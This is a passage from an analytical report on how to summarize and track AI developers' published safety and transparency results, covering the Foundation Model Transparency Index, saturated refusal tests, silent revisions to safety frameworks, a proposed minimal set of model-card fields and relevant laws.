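Researchers shouldn't pool tests that measure different things under the same label, results that one company dominates, or results that developers have probably selected for being favourable. An average is also misleading if an intervention, such as a new safeguard, helps some models and harms others. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a medical review, didn't pool rates whose prediction interval was wider than 10%, a limit set in advance. The interval for the five developers' rates would be much wider than that.

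### Summarizing results without pooling

The simplest alternative is a table with one row per company, giving the score, its uncertainty and the main test conditions. Sorting the rows by a characteristic that might explain the differences, such as the number of attempts allowed, is more informative than sorting them alphabetically. The median and range can go underneath, since both can be calculated without standard errors. For the five developers, the median is 9% and the range is 2 to 20%.

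When companies use different tests, a researcher can still count how many models improved and how many declined. Suppose eight developers each compare a new model with its predecessor on their own jailbreak test, and six of the new models do better. If improvement and decline were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time, so the count is weak evidence of a general improvement. With only five developers, even a unanimous result has a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

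The count should include every difference, however small. McKenzie and Brennan consider it unacceptable to count only statistically significant results, because a real improvement on a short test may not reach significance, and the count would then treat it as no improvement. Counting only the direction of each change ignores its size, and it will overstate improvement if developers drop tests on which the new model did worse.

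Researchers who don't pool should still explain what they did. *A review of the quantitative effectiveness evidence synthesis methods* looked at 143 reviews behind public health guidelines that contained no meta-analysis. Of these, 49% gave no reason for not pooling, and 37% gave at least one reason related to heterogeneity.

Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*, drew up a list of nine items that such reviews should report. They wrote it for studies of health interventions, but it needs little change for model cards:

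| SWiM item | What to report for model cards |
|---|---|
| Grouping | Which tests belong together and why, such as jailbreaks on models without filters |
| Standardized metric | The attack success rate, or whether the new model did better than the old one |
| Synthesis method | A median and range, or a count of directions |
| Priority | Which result represents a company that reports several |
| Heterogeneity | Which test conditions might explain the differences |
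| Certainty | How the researcher judged the strength of the evidence, including the risk from missing results |
| Presentation | What the tables show and how they order the rows |
| Results | An answer to the question that the method addresses, with the models that contributed to it |
| Limitations | How the choice of groups, metric and method restricts the conclusions |

### A review of essay scoring

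Studies of how well language models grade essays are harder to pool because they report their results inconsistently. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found 65 studies that compared models' grades with people's. They could use weighted kappa as a common measure for the 38 studies that reported it, but had to use correlations for another 22. A correlation can be high even when a model grades every essay two points too low. The remaining five studies used other measures.

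Li, Chen and colleagues had enough studies for a meta-analysis, but they didn't calculate a pooled kappa because the 38 studies didn't report the same quantity. Some gave the agreement for their best prompt only, some gave an average, and others gave a range over dozens of combinations of models and prompts. In one study, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59. Li, Chen and colleagues instead reported the range across all the studies, 0.00 to 0.97, and charted the distribution.

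Poor reporting also prevented them from explaining the differences. They had planned to record whether each study used prompt engineering or fine-tuned its model, but dropped both variables because the information was often missing or unclear. Agreement tended to be higher when the model received a detailed scoring guide and example essays, but this was only their impression. They suggest that a future meta-analysis could use only studies of standard essay collections, which would remove some of the differences between tasks and students. Estimating the effects of prompts and settings would still require studies to report them consistently.

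## Telling a real trend from a change in the measuring

An industry-wide trend is a change over time across the companies that build AI models, for instance in how much they disclose or how often attacks on their models succeed. It is real if it would still appear had researchers studied the same companies, asked the same questions and gathered the evidence in the same way each time. Four things can imitate one:

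- The dataset covers different companies.
- The indicators or tests have changed.
- Researchers gather information differently, for example by asking companies for it instead of searching.
- A company has altered an old document, so anyone who reads it today sees something other than what the company first published.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index ran into the first three of these within three editions.

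### The Transparency Index from 2023 to 2025

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 for ten developers in October 2023, 58 for 14 developers in May 2024, and 40.69 for 13 developers in December 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the last result, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a decline in 2025 after an improvement the year before. Much of both the rise and the fall comes from changes in the Transparency Index itself.

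*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the 100 indicators from 2023, but the team asked each developer to submit a report on all of them, where in 2023 it had searched the internet. Developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. Without these disclosures the average would have been about 44, so they account for roughly two thirds of the 21-point rise from 2023.

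AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 75, although the team scored the same model, Jurassic-2, in both editions. About half of its 2024 points came from new information. The rest of the rise must come from information that AI21 Labs published between the editions, or that the team missed or judged insufficient in 2023. The team also scored OpenAI on GPT-4 both times, and OpenAI made one new disclosure and gained one point.

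These disclosures did better inform the public. But developers made them in response to the Index, so the 2024 score partly measures what companies will reveal when asked. A dataset built only from model cards would have missed some of the rise in the score.

Wan and colleagues changed most of the Index's indicators for 2025. Nine stayed the same, 36 are modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and 55 are new. Several became stricter, while others became easier to meet because companies now need to disclose only the five largest data sources of each kind instead of all of them, and can earn some points by explaining that they lack the information and naming who has it.

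The rule for including companies changed as well. For the 2024 edition, the team scored only developers that submitted a report. It invited xAI, but xAI didn't take part and so didn't affect the average. In 2025 the team wrote its own reports on six companies that hadn't submitted one, and xAI's 14 points lowered the average.

### Holding the companies constant

The published scores and changes are enough to reconstruct a table for the nine companies in both of the last two editions:

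| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| Average of all nine | – | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| Published average, all companies | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |

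(One passage in the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28. Those are probably left over from a draft, because the 13 scores average 40.69 only with 46 and 31.)

The average score of the six companies in all three editions rose by 18 points and then fell by 10.8, while the published average rose by 21 and then fell by about 17. Over the whole period, the six companies gained 7.2 points on average, about twice the published gain.

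The average score of the nine companies that the Index scored in both 2024 and 2025 fell by only 6.1 points. The other 11 points of the published fall come from changes in which companies were scored. The five companies that dropped out after 2024 had averaged 62.6, while the four scored for the first time in 2025 averaged 21.5.

Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. This could matter a lot, because companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, while the others averaged 25. Without Anthropic and Mistral, the average for the remaining seven companies fell only 1.9 points, from 56.0 to 54.1.

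That figure probably understates the decline, because a company may stop submitting reports when it becomes less open. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the model's weights are available. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points on these and the others 3.5, so the two groups differ in more than whether they wrote a report. The average of the seven companies also masks large changes in both directions, since five companies' scores fell while IBM's rose 31 points and Writer's rose 16.

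A company that disclosed exactly as much in 2025 as in 2024 could have lost points because the new indicators were harder to meet, and the size of that loss can't be calculated from the total scores.

There is good evidence that some companies did disclose less. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta stopped disclosing how many chips it used, though it still gave the type. Mistral's 37-point fall is harder to interpret because the team scored an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the developers the team contacted submitted reports in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025.

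So Meta and OpenAI very likely became less transparent, although by how much is uncertain. The scores don't establish that the industry as a whole became less transparent.

### Repairing a broken series

The simplest remedy is to use a fixed panel, with the same companies in every edition, but the panel becomes outdated. One chosen in 2023 would leave out DeepSeek and xAI, however important they became. An analyst can instead compare each pair of consecutive years using all the companies present in both, then add up the changes. The eight companies present in both 2023 and 2024 rose by an average of 19 points, and the nine present in both 2024 and 2025 fell by an average of 6.1. Starting from the 2023 average of 37, this method gives 56 for 2024 and 50 for 2025, compared with published averages of 58 and 41.

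This corrects only for the change of companies. To handle changing questions, researchers can keep a core of indicators with identical wording and report it separately. Nine of the Index's indicators are unchanged, and averaging them for the six permanent companies would be a useful check, though nine are too few to represent transparency in general. Researchers who plan to maintain a dataset for years should fix a larger core at the start and add new questions without changing it.

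When researchers have to rewrite the questions, they should score one year under both the old and the new rules. Suppose a group of companies averages 55 under the old rules in 2024. In 2025, the same companies average 52 under the old rules and 46 under the new ones. Disclosure therefore fell by 3 points, and the stricter rules lowered the average by another 6.

An analyst can also use the year with two scores to continue the old series, a method called chain-linking. Statistical offices do this with price indices when they change the basket of goods. If the companies average 50 under the new rules in 2026, up from 46 in 2025, the analyst adds the 4-point gain to the old 2025 score of 52, and the linked series runs 55, 52, 56. Linking by ratio instead gives 52 × 50/46 = 56.5. Ratios can push a linked score above 100 when companies are near the top of the scale, so differences are safer here.

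Chain-linking would have required scoring 91 old indicators again for each of the nine returning companies, or 819 more cells. The companies' 2025 reports answer the new questions, so a coder who applied the old rules to those reports alone would miss information the companies had not been asked to give. Any mistake in the link also affects every later year. If the stricter rules removed 8 points instead of 6, every later score in the linked series would be 2 points too low.

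### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when most models score close to the maximum, so that it can hardly register further improvement. Take three successive models from one developer, each with 2.7 times the odds of replying safely that its predecessor had:

| | Old refusal test | New, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 98.2% | 73.1% |
| Model 2 | 99.3% | 88.1% |
| Model 3 | 99.8% | 95.3% |

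On an old test with 500 prompts, Model 2 would fail about three and Model 3 about one. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the series would look flat even though Model 3 improved on Model 2 as much as Model 2 improved on its predecessor.

Suppose the developer switches to the new test with Model 3. The published scores are then 98.2%, 99.3% and 95.3%, so the best model looks like the worst. If the developer also runs the new test on Model 2, readers can compare its 88.1% with Model 3's 95.3% and see the improvement. OpenAI did something similar in its July card, which gives scores on the current gore test for seven models.

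Retesting works only while the older model is still available, and the tester has to use the same version of it, with the same safeguards and elicitation. Outsiders often can't do this after a company withdraws a model, so the developer should run the new test on at least one predecessor before it stops using the old test. Two or three predecessors would be better, because the new test may be unusually hard for a single model.

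Disclosure indicators can become saturated too. Bommasani and colleagues named this as a possible reason for stricter thresholds, since most developers already satisfied many of the indicators. Developers earned 89% of the points for describing and testing their models' capabilities in 2024 and 40% under the new indicators in 2025, though nearly all the companies still published capability tests. One of the four indicators in this category covers overlap between training and test data. No company satisfied it, so every company lost 25 percentage points in the category on that indicator alone.

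### Safety frameworks that change without notice

Researchers can apply all these remedies and still get a trend wrong if the old documents have changed. The best evidence on this concerns safety frameworks, in which developers define risk thresholds and promise what they will do when a model reaches them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measured how often developers change these promises without saying so.

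Zhu collected every public version he could find of 12 developers' frameworks, 43 versions in all, along with each company's own account of what it had changed. He then traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who is responsible, how strongly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn of it.

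Four of the pairs are from xAI, which published no account of its changes. The other eight contain 392 material changes:

| Treatment in the company's account | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified, with its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the general subject mentioned | 134 | 34% |
| Not mentioned | 118 | 30% |

The study's headline rate of 64% combines the last two rows. In one case, OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access with a weaker clause on third-party testing, and did not list this among the 12 items in its change log. In another, Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from a threshold for faster AI development, but described the thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement.

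Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, but that figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share falls to about 48%, so the frameworks may have gained roughly as much as they lost.

His finding that companies are quieter about weakening than about strengthening is less secure. If partly announced changes count as silent, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. If only changes that a company didn't mention at all count, the figures are 33% and 30%, which is no real difference.

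The distinction between announced and partly announced changes therefore matters a lot, and the coders agreed least on it. Anthropic's Claude did the first coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually, ran the coding three more times and reviewed the disputed rows. This review barely changed the 64% figure, but it lowered the share of changes not mentioned at all from 53% to 30%. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. Their alpha on how the company had announced those changes was only about 0.6, which is too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard.

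Zhu was the only human coder, and 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's frameworks. It is still safe to conclude that companies' accounts leave out many changes, but independent human coders need to check the exact rates.

The study excludes model cards, so its rates don't apply to them. But many cards report whether a model has reached a threshold that a framework defines, so a change to the framework can distort a dataset of model cards. If a company raises the threshold, its next model may stay below the new threshold without being any safer.

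### Keeping dated copies

Companies sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them trivial. But Meta's replacement deleted a few words from its framework, narrowing the scope from models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones to only those that exceed them. Two researchers who cite "version 1.1" could therefore be describing different commitments.

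A dataset needs a hash of every document as well as a dated copy. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string. If the hash of today's file differs from the stored one, the file has changed. The researcher then compares the texts to see whether the change matters, since even a corrected typo produces a new hash. Web pages often contain menus or dates that change automatically, so it helps to hash the extracted text as well.

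A researcher's own hash can't prove when a company published something. An independent copy, such as one in the Internet Archive, is better evidence. Zhu had to rely on the archive for 14 files, and he couldn't retrieve three earlier versions of an Anthropic compliance document. Anthropic describes its changes to those versions in the document's change log, but nobody without copies can check that description.

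When a document changes, the dataset should add a new row and keep the old one. For trends, it makes sense to compare cards at the same age, such as 30 days after release. Otherwise an older card that has had a year of additions and corrections will look more complete than one published last week.

### Which average is the trend?

Even a perfectly consistent dataset can show opposite trends, depending on the weights. Suppose companies A and B both make their models harder to attack, and all of a company's models in a given year have the same attack success rate:

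| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's attack success rate | 20% | 16% |
| B's attack success rate | 4% | 3% |
| Models released by A and B | 1 and 4 | 4 and 1 |
| Share of use, A and B | 25% and 75% | 40% and 60% |
| Average by company | 12.0% | 9.5% |
| Average by release | 7.2% | 13.4% |
| Average by use | 8.0% | 8.2% |

The average by company falls, the average by release nearly doubles, and the average by use barely changes. The average by release rises only because company A, whose models are easier to attack, released more of them. With the weights fixed at their year 1 values, the average by release falls from 7.2% to 5.6%, and the average by use falls from 8.0% to 6.3%.

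Fixed weights are right for measuring whether companies are getting better at resisting attacks. The public's exposure should be measured with current usage shares, and in this example it did not improve because people moved to the weaker company. Weighting by release is rarely useful. In the Free Systems collection, it would mostly track how often OpenAI and Anthropic release models.

The choice of weights matters for the Transparency Index as well. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, Wan and colleagues classify AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer as selling mainly to businesses. Those four gained 9 points on average, while the other five, which all offer consumer apps, lost 18. The unweighted average for all nine fell by 6 points. An index weighted by consumer use would probably have fallen further, and one weighted by sales to businesses might have risen.

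## The smallest set of fields that would allow tracking

Much of this repair work would be unnecessary if developers stated a few more facts next to each score, but it is hard to choose which facts. *Evaluation Cards* extracted 730 recommendations on evaluation and reporting from 52 papers, far more than any developer could follow for every test in a card.

### A test for a minimal field

A field belongs in the smallest set if some comparison or trend would be impossible to interpret without it. A field meets this test if deleting it would leave identical records for two situations that call for different conclusions.

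OpenAI's gore refusal score fell from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each model was tested on 65 conversations, the fall is about 1.2 times its standard error, and chance could easily explain it. With 650 conversations each, it would be about 3.9 times its standard error, and Sol would almost certainly be worse. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the scores alone, so the dataset needs to record the number of test items.

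A dataset for comparing how well models resist attacks doesn't need a field for electricity use, because two models with the same attack success rate are equally resistant whatever their power consumption. A dataset for comparing environmental impact would need that field, so the smallest set depends on what the reader wants to know. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) makes a similar point using the accounting idea of materiality. Information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to change a reader's decision, and investors, governments and safety researchers make different decisions.

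Fields have to be removed from the list one at a time, because some can substitute for each other. If a card gives a success rate and its confidence interval, an analyst can usually do without the number of items. If it gives the success rate and the number of items, the analyst can roughly calculate the interval. Without either the interval or the number of items, the analyst can't judge the role of chance.

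Overlap between training data and test questions is a borderline case. It meets the criterion for inclusion for capability scores, because a model that has seen the answers can get the same score as a better one that hasn't. But overlap is hard to measure, so an easier substitute is to state whether the questions are public and, if so, since when.

### How medicine settles such lists

In medicine, a core outcome set lists the results that every trial of a disease should measure, and a reporting checklist lists what an article should report about how the researchers ran the trial.

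Core outcome sets were developed because trials of the same disease measured different things, so their results couldn't be pooled. The developers of a set usually start by collecting every outcome that earlier trials have used, and often interview patients to find outcomes the trials missed. Patients, doctors and researchers then rate each outcome from 1 to 9 over several rounds, and see the group's ratings between rounds. A common rule is to keep an outcome if at least 70% of people rate it 7 or higher and fewer than 15% rate it 3 or lower. The remaining outcomes are decided at a meeting.

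One of the oldest sets, for rheumatoid arthritis, dates from the early 1990s and includes pain, swollen joints, tender joints and physical function. Jamie Kirkham and colleagues reported in 2017 that about four fifths of the recent drug trials they examined had measured the full set, probably in part because medicines regulators had recommended similar outcomes.

The best-known checklist is CONSORT, which covers randomized trials and first appeared in 1996. In 2012, a Cochrane review led by Lucy Turner combined 50 evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest was for allocation concealment (whether the people enrolling patients could predict who would get which treatment). Articles in endorsing journals described it adequately 81%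 more often. But hardly any of the evaluations adjusted for other differences between the journals, and better journals may be more likely to endorse a checklist.

A randomized experiment by Kaitlyn Hair and colleagues (2019) was more discouraging. They split 1,689 animal studies submitted to the journal PLOS ONE into two groups and asked authors in one group to complete the ARRIVE checklist. No published paper in either group met every item, and only one item clearly improved. Nature's journals did somewhat better when their editors enforced a checklist. The share of their animal studies reporting all four main safeguards against bias rose from 0% to 16%, while it hardly changed at comparable journals.

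In 2019, the NeurIPS conference introduced a reproducibility checklist that McCaslin and colleagues call perhaps the most successful in machine learning. The share of accepted papers that came with code rose from about half to about three quarters that year, but the conference had also begun to encourage authors to submit code, so the increase can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

The evidence suggests that a checklist improves reporting modestly and needs someone to enforce it. Developers have less reason to comply than scientists do, because nobody can reject a model card the way a journal can reject a paper.

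### What the existing proposals ask for

| Proposal | What one record describes | Size | Main gap for tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | One chemical or biological test in a card | 28 criteria | Nothing on changes since the last card |
| Transparency Atlas | One model | 20–30 fields | Few details of how a test was run |
| Every Eval Ever | One run of an evaluation | 7 required fields, plus 4 per result | Most test conditions are optional |
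| Canadian government advice | One evaluation | 5 kinds of information | No exact fields |
| Partnership on AI | One company | Draft recommendations | Written for investors and corporate reports |

STREAM is the most thorough, with 28 criteria in six categories: three on the threat a test relates to, nine on how the test was built and graded, three on elicitation, three on the model's performance, five on human or other baselines, and five on interpretation. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, wrote a model answer for each criterion, and added a three-page template. They call this version 1 of the standard and expect to revise it.

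STREAM counts only information in the card itself, even when the paper that introduced the test gives the missing detail. This saves readers a search, but it would penalize Google DeepMind for publishing full results in separate reports. For a dataset, a precise link from the card is enough if the researcher keeps a copy of the linked document.

The Atlas, by Mamirov and colleagues, proposes a shorter core set of fields for all high-impact models, such as intended use, exact benchmark names, broad types of training data and known risks. Developers would publish these fields in a structured, machine-readable file alongside the PDF or web page. This would solve the problem of 947 different section names, but most comparisons would still be unreliable if the file gave only each benchmark's name and score.

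Every Eval Ever, by Batzner and colleagues, requires only seven fields for each run, and three of them are administrative, such as the record's own identifier. The service that ran the model is an optional field, and it is missing from about 99% of the runs. Most of the results come from published papers, many of which may never have named the service. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues' archive of individual answers requires the benchmark's version.

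Governments have mostly given advice without defining fields. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), says evaluators should at minimum explain a test's purpose and method, the model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a consensus among an international network of such bodies that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out how much to require. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), which also covers models, asks readers which parts should be required, recommended or suggested. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on a separate draft that includes a section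 on analysing and reporting results.

A draft from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, helps companies decide what to tell investors and others about the risks and opportunities of AI. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who have both worked for the organization, say that benchmark results are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. They may be right about investors, but a policymaker who wants to know whether models are becoming easier to misuse will need at least some test results. Their principles of comparability and consistency, taken from financial and sustainability reporting, also apply to model cards.

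### Ten candidate fields

The list below is a synthesis. No organization has adopted it, and no expert panel has rated its fields, as panels do for core outcome sets. STREAM covers six of the ten fields more or less directly: the model version, the counts, the metric, elicitation, safeguards and the reference point. The other four come from the remaining proposals and from the problems researchers face when comparing cards.

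| Field | Ambiguity it removes |
|---|---|
| 1. Exact model version, and date of the test | Whether two scores under one name belong to the same model |
| 2. Test name, version, subset and answer format, and whether the questions are public | Whether one model faced easier questions or could have seen them in training |
| 3. Number of items, and runs or attempts per item | Whether a difference could be chance, and whether a score is an average or the best of several tries |
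| 4. Metric, scoring rule and grader, which direction is better, and uncertainty | Whether the same word stands for the same quantity |
| 5. Elicitation, harness and budget | Whether a low score reflects the model or a weak attempt |
| 6. Safeguards on or off | Whether a score shows what the model can do or what a user can get from it |
| 7. Who ran the test, and who paid for or controlled it | Whether the tester had an interest in the result |
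| 8. Reference point, such as an earlier model or human experts | Whether 60% is a high score or a low one |
| 9. Reason for any omission | Whether a blank means "not run", "withheld" or "not applicable" |
| 10. Changes since the previous card | Whether a trend comes from the models or from the testing |

The first six fields cover all eight conditions for comparing two scores. Field 9 applies to tests as well as to details, so a developer would list every test in its previous card that is missing from the new one and give a reason. This would make it much harder to drop a bad result quietly. The list wouldn't include a test that the developer ran for the first time and never mentioned.

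Field 10 should state whether the developer kept each test, renamed it, changed its questions or grader, or replaced it. If the questions or grader changed, the developer should also give the previous model's score on the new version of the test.

For field 7, "third party" alone isn't enough, because an outside tester may depend on the developer for access, money or permission to publish. Naming a standard the tester follows, such as AEF-1, would give readers more information than the word "independent". SecureBio follows AEF-1, which it helped write with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and has published reports separately from the developers whose models it tested.

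The list omits several fields that STREAM includes, such as an example question, which helps readers see what a test measures, and the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key, which help readers judge its quality. Both would be good additions, but an analyst can follow the trend without them if the test stays the same from one card to the next. A reviewer deciding whether a test is any good would need much more than this list.

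### The fields for one published score

For GPT-5.6 Sol's gore refusal score in OpenAI's July 2026 card, the candidate fields look like this:

| Field | What the card gives | Consequence of what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version and date | "GPT-5.6 Sol" and the card's date; *exact version and test date blank* | Nobody can tell whether a later update behaves the same way |
| 2. Test | Private set of challenging prompts, gore category; *version blank* | Readers depend on OpenAI to say when the prompts change |
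| 3. Counts | *Blank* | The fall from GPT-5.5 may or may not be chance |
| 4. Metric | Share of acceptable replies, higher is better; *grader version and uncertainty blank* | A stricter grader would look like a worse model |
| 5. Elicitation | *Blank* | The score may apply at only one level of reasoning effort |
| 6. Safeguards | Product filters off | – |
| 7. Tester | OpenAI | – |
| 8. Reference point | Six other models on the same test | – |
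| 9. Omissions | Not applicable, since the card reports the test | – |
| 10. Changes | Renamed from "violence"; general warning about new policies, graders and datasets | Readers can't tell which of these changes affected this score |

OpenAI already provides three fields in full and parts of four others. The two missing fields, the counts and the elicitation settings, would add perhaps two lines to the card if they are the same for every refusal test in the table.

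Cards from the previous year had similar gaps. Reed and colleagues looked at one of Anthropic's private tests, on knowledge of biological weapons, for which the Claude 4 card did give the number of questions, 33. With that few questions, a score near 70% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, and a single question is worth about three points. Because the card gives the number of questions, readers can see that a small change between models may not mean much.

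### What the law would supply

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest of current laws to regulating model cards. It requires developers to publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model, and a model card can serve as that report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as confidentiality and security allow.

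The law doesn't mention item counts, uncertainty or elicitation. A developer could probably comply with a few paragraphs saying that it tested for biological risk and found the results acceptable. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but the public doesn't see these.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow SB 53 closely, so it adds little to the list of fields. The main difference is that large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large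 frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits would make the existing entries more trustworthy if the auditors compare them with the company's test logs.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must disclose much more, but mostly in private. Signing is voluntary and is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign when the Code appeared in 2025. For the most capable models, signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report. It covers how they ran and scored each evaluation, how they elicited the model's capabilities, and how the results compare with human baselines and earlier versions. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation. An appendix requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation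 and Science's *Best Practice* notes. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only if it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

| Field | Public under SB 53 | To the AI Office under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version and date | Release date | Version and release details |
| 2. Test | Only as part of a summary | The tests and tasks |
| 3. Counts | No | No explicit count, but samples of answers |
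| 4. Metric | Summary of results | Scores and scoring method |
| 5. Elicitation | No | Yes |
| 6. Safeguards | No status for each test | Evaluation settings and a description of safeguards |
| 7. Tester | How far third parties were involved | External evaluators' reports, where available |
| 8. Reference point | No | Human baselines, where applicable, and earlier versions |
| 9. Omissions | Reasons for redactions | Justification if no external evaluator took part |
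| 10. Changes | Material changes to the safety framework, with a justification | Updates to the report |

California's law guarantees public access to parts of some fields, but to no field in full. So the AI Office in Brussels would hold most of the information researchers need, in a fairly standard form, but researchers couldn't use it. The AI Office could help a great deal by publishing the least sensitive fields, such as test names, counts and the status of safeguards. Signatories might object, though the companies wouldn't have to collect anything new.

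The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that it includes independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unintended access. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds internal controls and oversight by company boards. According to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the White House said in December that the companies had committed to set minimum standards for AI oversight by 31 January 2027. This oversight covers how a company supervises its own work, so the standards may well supply none of the ten fields. The companies could still agree to include some of them, and the eight weeks before the deadline are a good time to ask.

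*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank IAPS, sets out a common format for reports on the risks of a developer's internal AI use. The format is meant to satisfy the EU Code and two other regulatory frameworks at once. A common format for test results could also satisfy several sets of rules.

### Objections and replies

Publishing the details of a test can help people misuse a model. ISED gives the example of jailbreak research, where a full description would give attackers instructions. It recommends three levels of disclosure: one for the public, one for trusted bodies such as governments, and one for the model's developer.

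This is a good reason to withhold prompts, attack methods and dangerous answers, but none of the ten fields requires them. Knowing the number of questions in a bioweapons test doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Elicitation is the most sensitive field, but a developer can write "professional attackers, 40 hours each, several methods" without describing the methods. If the result itself is sensitive because publishing it would advertise what a model can do, the developer can enter "withheld" and have an outside body confirm the details, as STREAM suggests.

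Developers write model cards under time pressure, and a card may cover dozens of tests. Ten fields for each of 50 tests would make 500 entries, but many would be the same for a whole group of tests, and the developer's software already records others when it runs the tests. Batzner and colleagues have written converters that automatically turn the logs of three common harnesses into structured records. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own examples, they found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria.

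The main expense is new work, such as paying experts for a human baseline. The list requires only the reference point that the developer used, which can be an earlier model. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has the resources to report how many questions it asked. Small developers still deserve some leniency, and ISED suggests that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risk and likely impact.

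ISED also warns that overly rigid standards can encourage companies to game them. A developer could fill in every field with vague phrases such as "standard settings". STREAM addresses this with narrow questions. For example, "does it state whether the answer key was reviewed independently?" is harder to satisfy with vague wording than "does it describe how the test was developed?"

The list gives developers less to game than a fixed test would, because no score on it is better than another. Developers could still run fewer tests to save work, or stop reporting tests with embarrassing details, and their stated reasons for omissions would reveal only some of this. An index that awards points for complete fields would make the problem worse if it ignored how many tests a card covers, because a developer with one well-documented test would then score higher than a developer with 40 decent ones.

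Evaluation is changing quickly, so if companies and regulators settle on a list of fields now, it could become outdated and hard to replace. A standard from 2018, for example, would have had no field for the tools an agent may use or the limit on its reasoning length.

That is a strong argument against setting a fixed list of tests for companies to run, but a weaker one against asking how they ran their tests. Any test has items or tasks, a tester and a date, so those fields should last. The elicitation field is most likely to change. Every Eval Ever handles this by numbering the versions of its format and adding fields without rewriting old records, and a shorter list of fields could do the same. Waiting also risks losing information, because details missing from 2026 may be impossible to recover in 2028, when the model is no longer available.

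A neat table can give readers false confidence in bad evidence. McCaslin and colleagues stress that a card can fully meet the STREAM standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, and that nobody should judge a model's safety by the standard alone. The entries could also be wrong. Ben Goldacre's team checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals that endorsed the CONSORT reporting standard, and found that 58 had reported their outcomes incorrectly enough to need a correction letter.

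This is the most serious objection, because people trust a structured file more readily than prose even though it is no easier to verify. A dataset should therefore record whether anyone outside the company has checked an entry, and how. Goldacre's example also supports the case for reporting. His team could find the errors only because researchers had registered their planned outcomes in advance, so the team could compare the articles with those plans. Standard fields would similarly let auditors compare what a company reports with its logs.

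### A common test or common reporting

Alternatively, an independent body could run the same test on every company's models under the same conditions, so nobody would have to reconstruct those conditions from a model card.

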